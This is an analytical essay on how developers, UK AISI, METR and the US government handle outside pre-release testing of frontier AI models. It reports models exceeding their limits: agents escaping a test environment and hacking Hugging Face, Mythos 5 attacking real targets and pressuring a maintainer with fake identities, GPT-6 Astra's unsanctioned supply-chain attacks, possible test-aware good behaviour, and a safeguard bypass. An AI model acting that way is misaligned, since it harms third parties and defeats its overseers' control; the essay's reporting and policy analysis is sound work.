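A developer that tests its own model decides which results to publish and how to word them. An outside evaluator takes away some of that choice and may publish unwelcome findings, as UK AISI did in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute tested OpenAI's model before release, with its cyber filters off, in scenarios that other AI models simulated entirely, so nothing could reach a real computer. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

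The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's release. The result may have embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI could fairly object that many readers would miss that the test used a version without filters, which customers don't ordinarily get.

Findings can also reach bodies with more power than the evaluator. The AI Office, for example, can read UK AISI's public reports and could ask OpenAI about them. A developer that cooperates with a friendly institute may therefore be supplying evidence to a regulator. It could insist that the results stay confidential, but it would then lose most of the credibility it hoped to gain from the test.

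Developers have less reason to fear delay, because voluntary evaluators cannot impose it. Only a body with legal or political power over a company could make it wait. The four weeks (20 business days) that Charnock and colleagues propose is a long time if a competitor is about to release a similar model. But companies can avoid this delay by giving evaluators less time, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or by releasing the model before the evaluators publish.

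Contracts let developers keep some control over what evaluators publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

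The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI's staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad finding, though it can still easily leave readers unable to check it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A government institute would probably find such terms harder to accept, since ministers may have to explain its conclusions to a parliament.

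Evaluators also depend on developers' employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may have made some employees more cautious. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

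OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

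The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their contacts with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

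OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both might be partly true, since Korbak could have broken a rule about sharing information while doing what he understood to be his job. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has continued to work with METR, which was one of the four assessors it signed with in November. But employees who don't know which messages to an evaluator could get them fired will probably send fewer. This would be an even bigger problem for a foreign government's evaluators, because an employee's contacts with them would look more suspicious than contacts with an American non-profit.

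### Dangerous capabilities

A careless evaluator could let criminals reach a model that has no safeguards. In May 2026, the evaluator METR learned that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff.

During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer gave outsiders a way into a database of unpublished results. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive model data. METR took the service offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found it. The hackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any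 private data.

METR treats both this and the stolen key as near-misses, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. These attackers were apparently ordinary criminals. An intelligence service would be more skilled and patient, and would find a government institute with several companies' unreleased models a very attractive target. Such an institute needs better protection than a non-profit does, and can probably get it.

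Published results can also help competitors and attackers. When UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network, other developers learned that a model could do this, and criminals learned that it might be worth trying with whatever model they could get. But developers publish many similar scores themselves, so this risk is a weak reason to keep evaluators out. It is a better reason to keep full transcripts private, since they show how the model succeeded.

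A model can also do harm during an evaluation, without anyone stealing it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this nearly happened in July 2026. The institute was testing seven models on cyber challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

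In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. The activity began on 25 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering it.

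UK AISI first disclosed the incident on 4 August, and both UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. UK AISI accepted that its choices had contributed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off at its request. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went beyond its scope. UK AISI said it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

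Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees on the main facts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

The evaluator's mistakes only partly explain what the model did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for UK AISI and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. UK AISI (2026) still says that a test environment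 must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Other evaluators besides governments have made this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls three incidents, reported by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside cyber tests. Anthropic later counted four, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

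A developer bears some of the consequences of such failures, whoever set up the test. News headlines about the British incident named Anthropic's model. Anthropic's first response did not blame the institute and called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and finer controls on internet access.

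None of these accounts describes a developer's weights, unreleased model or trade secrets leaking from a government evaluator. Hurel and colleagues note that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so the lack of reported leaks is mildly reassuring. But a skilled spy might leave no trace, and a government that discovered a theft might not announce it. The documented failures suggest that developers should worry at least as much about what a model can reach from an evaluator's computers as about who might break into them.

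### What developers gain

Developers also benefit from outside testers' expert findings. A METR pilot exercise found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Public disclosure of such flaws embarrasses OpenAI, but leaving them for a misbehaving model to exploit would be much worse.

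UK AISI has done similar work for Anthropic. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests on two released Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5. Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, these examined whether it would misbehave given the opportunity. The institute calls such evaluations "nascent", and a developer has more to gain from a second team's testing while the methods are still uncertain.

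The July incident also gave Anthropic a failure to study. In later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, eWeek reports. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain why newer models behave better. UK AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If that is the reason, a developer that relied on its own interpretation could release a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

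That willingness to disagree in public also makes an evaluator's approval more credible. If UK AISI had never published anything like its report on GPT-6 Astra, its favourable findings would be easier to dismiss. Companies that show an evaluator more can also get a firmer statement in their favour, provided the evidence supports one. METR (2026) says that the breadth and depth of its work for the *Frontier Risk Report* let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

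Goodwill from governments is harder to measure, but companies clearly value it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. The European Commission publicly praised OpenAI's offer to give the EU access. Officials may be more sympathetic to a cooperative company when they write rules or investigate an incident. For an American developer, though, goodwill in London or Brussels is worth less than goodwill in Washington, where officials can forbid it to share the model at all.

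## How the US government decides which foreigners may see American models

Congress has passed no law on whether an American company may let a foreign government test its unreleased models. The executive branch has dealt with the question through a policy paper, voluntary agreements, a presidential order, an export-control letter and private requests. Only the letter was legally binding on a company, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. But companies have also complied with requests they were free to refuse, so a measure's legal force is a poor guide to its effect.

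### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out the Trump administration's general approach. It recommends actions to federal agencies and imposes no requirements on companies. It assigns CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also examine adversaries' systems and assess "the state of international AI competition".

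The plan's reason for testing American models is that adversaries will probably have similar ones soon. On this view, a test result is partly intelligence about future threats, and governments are usually reluctant to share intelligence.

The plan treats allies mainly as customers and as partners in export control. It recommends exporting American hardware, models and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", since those countries might otherwise turn to rivals. It also calls for allies to copy American export controls, with secondary tariffs as one way to press them. It is mostly critical of international governance bodies, saying that too many of their efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies.

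The plan's chapter on this subject does not mention foreign evaluators. It neither allows nor forbids a developer to show an unreleased model to an allied institute, so officials could have used the plan to support either answer. A country that buys American models has good reason to want to check them, but every foreign institute that holds a model is another place from which an adversary might steal it.

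### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, notes in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. So American developers do not object in principle to giving their most sensitive versions to at least their own government.

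The announcement mentions neither a role for foreign partners nor a rule against similar arrangements abroad, and Anthropic kept working with UK AISI after signing with CAISI. But the announcement only summarises the agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether they limit what a developer may show to a foreign institute. The agreements are also not law, so the two sides can change them whenever an administration's priorities change, as they already have once.

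### The first look under the June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that offered the government access to the most capable models before almost anyone else outside the company that developed them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

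A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The order promises protection for the company's intellectual property and confidential information. An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

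All of this is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order does not mention foreign evaluators either. A foreign institute could perhaps get early access as a trusted partner, but the purpose of that access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which fits an American bank or power company better than a foreign testing body. The institute would also have to wait until the US government's access period ended. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the government takes its full 30 days, the institute gets the model on 31 March, and the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend would last until about 28 April. A developer that wants to release in mid-April will be tempted to shorten the foreign test rather than the American one, because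 it has more to fear from US officials.

Because the threshold is secret, an allied institute also cannot know in advance whether the model it wants to test is one that Washington expects to see first. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so in theory a developer could freely share a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking, though few frontier models are likely to have that combination.

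### The directive of 12 June

On the afternoon of 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but only Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was open to the public.

Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but kept its other models available. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Checking its direct customers would not have been enough, because many businesses had built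 Claude into their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a foreign employee or contractor might be using the model through that software.

The government imposed the export control after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, said that officials imposed the control as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

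Anthropic's account is very different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

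Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named specific rival models that anyone could have tried, so it is unlikely to have invented the result. The Amazon technique probably gave attackers little they did not already have. Officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would let attackers do, given how good the underlying model was at hacking. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a much broader bypass eventually.

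UK AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release, so the directive came too late to keep those safeguards from a foreign evaluator. It would still have stopped British staff from doing any further work on either model.

### Whether testing a model counts as exporting it

American export controls cover technology as well as physical goods. Companies normally learn from published regulations which exports need a licence. The Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. The legal website Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the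 first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter technically imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, so Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence covering a single foreign user, such as an allied institute. Instead, it concentrated on getting the whole requirement lifted.

The letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States. The second relies on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company gives controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to France, even though the code never left California. The directive therefore also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a rule might keep some of the researchers who could fix a model's problems from working on it.

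It is much less clear that a person who only uses a model receives an export. The user sends a prompt, the model runs on the company's servers, and the user gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. In 2016 the department also said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

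The regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The department could argue that a chatbot's answers are controlled technology because users can extract the model's abilities through distillation, but the exclusion for compiled software makes that argument seem weak.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop cyberattack tools. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. However, he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and not particular answers.

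The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that a model's output is informational material that the law protects from such controls.

The legal position therefore depends on what kind of access an evaluator gets. The government's case for restricting access is weakest when a British tester queries a model on Anthropic's servers and strongest when a company hands over weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Sharing confidential documents about the design of a safety filter is probably closer to sharing weights, because the documents reveal how the developer built its product. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which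 would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. If it became law, the government would have a much stronger case against remote testing.

In June, Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for an export control but obeyed it within hours, because defying one can lead to criminal penalties. A court might eventually have ruled that queries are not exports, but Anthropic had a new model to sell and could not wait that long.

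### How the controls ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when he wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. Access to both resumed the next day.

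In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The finding about the old safeguards is surprising, because another part of the same department had just shut the model down over their supposed weakness.

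In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests. The offer covered only the US government, although Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

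Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. This matters for foreign evaluators because the controls could return for almost any reason, including a dispute about who abroad has seen a model.

As of 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. It was still coordinating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to give them the model.

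### The government's role in choosing early users

On 26 June, OpenAI similarly restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, though it had not received a letter. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also objected publicly, saying that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

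On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounted to government approval of a public release, although no law required such approval.

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two anonymous sources, that officials had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could get the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had chosen the members of its equivalent, Daybreak. One of the sources said that future programmes of this kind would need explicit government approval for each partner.

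The new power was connected to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week to find and fix software vulnerabilities with private companies. The June order had called for a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate that work. According to CNBC's source, the White House would also decide who got new models through Gold Eagle.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement on X less than three weeks earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

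The denial and the report may both be accurate in a narrow sense. The official was talking about releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model before its release. The June order gives the government a part in choosing those early partners. The companies may also have been legally free to ignore the government's preferences, but OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days and is unlikely to have treated a request from the same administration as optional.

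CNBC's report was mainly about access to use models. A foreign evaluator that receives a model outside these programmes might not need anyone's approval. But a government that wants to vet a power company before it can use a model would probably be at least as concerned about a foreign state that wants the version without safeguards.

By 1 August officials had completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for. It sets up pre-release tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

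The White House showed the framework to selected companies but did not publish it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Foreign governments could not read the framework either, though it might affect when they could test a model.

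### The case for letting Washington go first

A model that finds software flaws will find them in American hospitals, banks and government networks. The June order tells agencies to strengthen those systems, and the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists defence and civilian government networks among its priorities. If officials see the model first, they can start repairs before anyone else knows what it can do. Each additional party that holds the model during that time makes a leak more likely. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House gave much the same reason for its short-lived September request about UK AISI, saying it wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

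This is a good argument for a short delay. The worst leak would involve a version without safeguards, and UK AISI's July cyber tests showed that even an experienced institute can make dangerous mistakes. But the argument weakens as the delay gets longer. Thirty days is enough to patch the most urgent flaws, but many hospitals and small utilities will still be running old software a year later. If the US government waited until all its systems were secure, no ally would test a new model before release.

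The administration also wants to keep advanced capabilities away from adversaries. The Action Plan calls for stopping them from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", and American accusations of distillation by Chinese companies show why officials take this seriously. This concern easily justifies refusing a Chinese institute. With an allied institute, the relevant danger is that a spy or thief will steal the model from it, and the government could reduce that risk by setting security conditions. The June directive treated a British tester the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, so it was much broader than this purpose requires.

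The events behind that directive also suggest that more testers would be useful. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers then found a bypass that officials considered serious enough to shut the model down. If the bypass was that dangerous, another competent group can find what several others have missed.

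### The critics' case

Most critics accept that the government has a legitimate interest in dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Critics mainly object that the existing process is neither transparent nor set out in law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration were unclear about how the programme worked. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards and that NIST publish criteria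 for partners. Published criteria would make it easier for a foreign institute to find out whether it could qualify, although the centres checking the standards would all be American.

Publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train models to pass it and might reveal which attacks worry the NSA, so there is good reason to keep the test questions secret. These risks are a weak reason to hide the rules on who may become a trusted partner or how long a company should wait before sharing a model with an ally.

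Critics also object to the pressure on companies. Spencer Fane argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make a voluntary framework coercive in practice. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the administration had effectively created the licensing regime that its order disclaimed. RUSI adds that companies have commercial reasons to please Washington. Early government access can help a developer win government contracts, and without a shared standard each company has to negotiate its terms alone. Anthropic was in an especially weak position because the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March.

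Allies may look elsewhere for AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the June directive showed the administration's programme for exporting American AI was "no longer relevant" to its decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026), Kerry thinks that other countries' desire for AI sovereignty will hinder American exports. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the volatility of American policy undercuts global safety and governance.

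Some people close to the administration share this worry. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but two weeks later he warned against departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and he called this "concerning". Users who turned to a Chinese open-weight model would not have to worry about the US government switching it off.

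RUSI mentions a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a group of British companies that plans to build a sovereign frontier model. The directive probably explains only part of this, since governments had wanted more independence long before June 2026. A sovereign model would not solve the evaluation problem, because British hospitals would still face attacks by people using American models, and the British government would still want to know what those models could do.

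### What a refusal now tells outsiders

Before June 2026, no published US rule stopped a developer from giving a foreign evaluator a closed model. If a company refused a request then, it was probably following its own judgement about the evaluator, the cost or the risk, although informal government pressure may have started before June. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the order, so those talks began around 21 April. A company in such talks has reason not to surprise officials by sending its best model abroad.

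Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully let foreign testers use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, so their lack of access in that period is not evidence that Anthropic was unwilling. The directive did not cover its other models, so refusing to let a foreign institute test Claude Opus 4.8, for example, would have been Anthropic's own decision.

Refusals since then are much harder to interpret. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of the June letter quickly because Anthropic announced it. Another company might obey one without disclosing it. A private request from officials leaves even less evidence, and a developer that wants to stay on good terms with them may withhold a model before they ask.

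A developer that doesn't want the AI Office to look inside its model can also blame American security policy rather than admit that it fears a fine. The AI Office would struggle to disprove this excuse because the framework is unpublished.

Outsiders can still get some evidence of who decided to refuse access by comparing a company's decisions in similar cases. If it gives a model to one allied institute but refuses another, and the US government has not distinguished between the two, the company probably made the choice itself. The same is true if it keeps refusing after officials have withdrawn their objection. A willing company can also offer what the government has not restricted, such as an older model, an account of its internal tests or access on the day of release. If it offers none of these, government pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

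## American developers and the British AI Security Institute

UK AISI's record is the best evidence that American developers will open unreleased models to a foreign government. Although it had no legal right to access any model, the institute has tested some of theirs before release and without safeguards, and it has published results that were probably unwelcome to the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked two of the companies to make the institute wait, but it dropped the request in October.

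### Why the institute got in

Britain sought access to frontier models months before the Bletchley summit. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the country "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A company could have honoured that wording by sending a model on release day, but British officials could cite the promise when they asked for more.

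The institute also hired people who knew how the companies worked. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist for several years, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government at below private-sector salaries, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. Such testers also need less help from a developer's engineers.

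Government funding made this possible, starting with £100 million for the institute's predecessor, a taskforce set up in 2023. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls UK AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute can therefore pay for long tests and build its own tools. One of them, an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect, is now used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

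Government security vetting also matters, and UK AISI's staff go through it. The institute designs its hardest hacking tests with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which gives it knowledge of real attacks that private evaluators usually lack. American companies would have reason to refuse an evaluator with the same kind of connection in a rival state. They can tolerate UK AISI's connection because Britain and the United States already share intelligence, and because the two governments agreed in April 2024 that their AI institutes would work together on testing.

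UK AISI probably got access because it combined low legal risk with testers skilled enough to justify the effort of working with them. Britain's alliance with the United States is not enough to explain the access, since France and Japan are also American allies with their own institutes, and neither has published a comparable series of pre-release tests. UK AISI's lack of regulatory power is not enough either, because many bodies cannot fine a developer and few of them get its unreleased models.

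### A slow start

The first publicly confirmed test came about a year after the 2023 promises. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved and how long they would take. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute a new model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed some form of early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

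Some of this was a fair complaint about a new organisation still working out its methods. Meta went further. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, said developers could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This objection is a serious problem for any foreign evaluator. If a company gives Britain two weeks with a model, other allies can ask for the same, and a release could have to wait for all of them.

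UK AISI's first well-documented pre-release test was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. SC Magazine reported that August that the institute had shared its results with its American counterpart, with which OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements that month. Clark wrote at the time that he was looking forward to having the American institute test Anthropic's next model before deployment. The British government had therefore apparently tested an unreleased Claude before the American government did. Two years later, the White House would insist on the opposite order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already stressing in 2024 that testing should happen "at the national level".

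The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Publicly available jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get past safeguards) worked against most of the safeguards that the American team tested. In December the institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges. The best earlier model in the comparison had solved 35%. The public saw both sets of results only after the models were on sale.

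### The record by developer

The tests below are public examples, not a full list. All six companies took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments, so the agreements column lists only their additional promises to Britain.

| Developer | Further agreement with Britain | Models tested before release | Kind of access | Example of a published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 promise of early access; memorandum with the government, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot of Opus 4.5, Fable 5; almost certainly Mythos 5.2. Not Mythos 5.1 | Queries; details and several versions of safety filters; cyber filters off in some tests | Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
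| OpenAI | 2023 promise of early access; memorandum with the government, 2025 | o1, GPT-6 Astra; almost certainly GPT-6.2 Astra | Queries; details and several versions of safety filters; cyber filters off; visible reasoning in at least one test | GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulations |
| Google DeepMind | 2023 promise of early access; research memorandum, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Early access on unpublished terms | Google's launch announcement gave no results |
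| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
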